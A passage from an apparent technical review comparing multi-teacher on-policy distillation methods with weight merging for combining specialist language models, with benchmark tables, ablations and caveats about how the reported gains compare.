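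By the paper's measure, plain distillation recovered 35.6% of the specialists' gain over the SFT model, and the full method recovered 83.4%. Part of that difference came from a change in batch settings. With the new settings, plain distillation scored 29.28, or 54% of the gain, so the fairer comparison is 54% against 83%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, weighted each domain by its *skill gap*, which is the teacher's score on a set of problems minus a running average of the student's score during training. A domain's weight falls as this gap closes and rises again if the student gets worse. They also started the student from a task-arithmetic merge of the specialists instead of the SFT model. They argue that disagreement between student and teacher is the wrong signal, because a student can write differently from its teacher and still solve as many problems.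 In mathematics, the student had already caught up with its teacher in 170 of the 200 recorded steps, although their probabilities still differed.

They used the same SFT model and specialists as Gao and colleagues, so the two sets of six-benchmark averages can be compared:

| Model | Gao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared SFT model | 25.67 | 24.92 |
| Plain distillation | 28.05 | 31.36 |
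| Task arithmetic | 30.46 | 31.48 |
| Open-MOPD | 31.24 | 31.39 |
| Merge, then skill-gap distillation | – | 32.22 |
| Three specialists, each on its own domain | 32.35 | 31.10 |

In the second team's tests, the advantage of Open-MOPD over plain distillation almost disappeared, and merging the weights did as well as either. The two teams' average scores for the same specialists differ by 1.25 points, which is more than the 0.83 points by which skill-gap distillation beat Open-MOPD. The separate evidence for the skill gap as a signal is also weak. When both versions started from the SFT model and trained for 50 steps, the skill-gap version scored 31.38 and the disagreement version scored 31.09. In the main run, code received the largest share of the training, about 40%, but the code score still fell by 1.1 points.

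### Specialists that have moved far away

The specialists in these experiments stayed fairly close to the shared model because each was trained only with RL. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists that went through large-scale SFT before RL. Plain distillation recovered only 30.0% of their average gain, the best weight merge 42.3% and Open-MOPD 69.2%.

Their own method starts from an average of the shared model and all six specialists. It chooses prompts that the specialist answers correctly and the shared model doesn't, and later repeats the ones the student still fails. It averages the loss over each response, then over each domain, then over the domains, so neither long answers nor large datasets get extra weight. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as one more teacher, on prompts the shared model could already solve. This recovered 91.3%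 of the gain. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Gain recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Choose prompts at random | 77.4% |
| Learn only from the token the student wrote | 72.6% |
| Start from the shared model | 71.4% |
| Remove the frozen copy | 60.8% |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 60.7% |

Random prompts lowered the distillation loss further but produced a weaker model, probably because the student and specialists already agreed on most of them. When the researchers averaged the loss over all tokens, agent tasks received the largest share of training, yet the model became worse at them than it was before distillation.

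Ten more updates, aimed mainly at general reasoning, raised the recovery to 97.0%. These percentages magnify small differences. The specialists averaged 73.67 on the benchmarks and the shared model 70.10, so ten percentage points of recovery equal less than 0.4 benchmark points. Four of the six abilities were measured only with internal tests, which other researchers can't check. In a second experiment with public data and models, the method recovered 97.5%, compared with 94.1% for the strongest earlier method.

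### When merging weights is enough

If specialists stay close enough to the shared model, distillation may be unnecessary. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that, for small changes, distillation and a suitable merge of the specialists' weights optimise the same objective. The merge has to account for how strongly each weight affects the model's output probabilities, so a plain average is generally not enough.

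In Qiu's experiment, the specialists' changes were only 0.04% to 0.50% as large as the model's weights. Qiu merged the specialists with TIES, a method that resolves cases where specialists moved the same weight in opposite directions. When all the specialists were available at the end, the merged model beat every distilled model by more than 3 points. Merging them one stage at a time instead produced a model that gave safe answers to only 19.6% of a set of harmful prompts.

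For specialists that have moved further, merging still gives distillation a better starting point. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does this with five specialists in tasks that involve images, from reading documents to operating software. Training on the specialists' recorded responses is another inexpensive option, especially for agents, because on-policy distillation needs a live environment to respond to every command. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this can recover most of the gain if the specialists are close to the student and the developer keeps only correct responses. With their own, more distant specialists, it recovered 10.7% of the gain.
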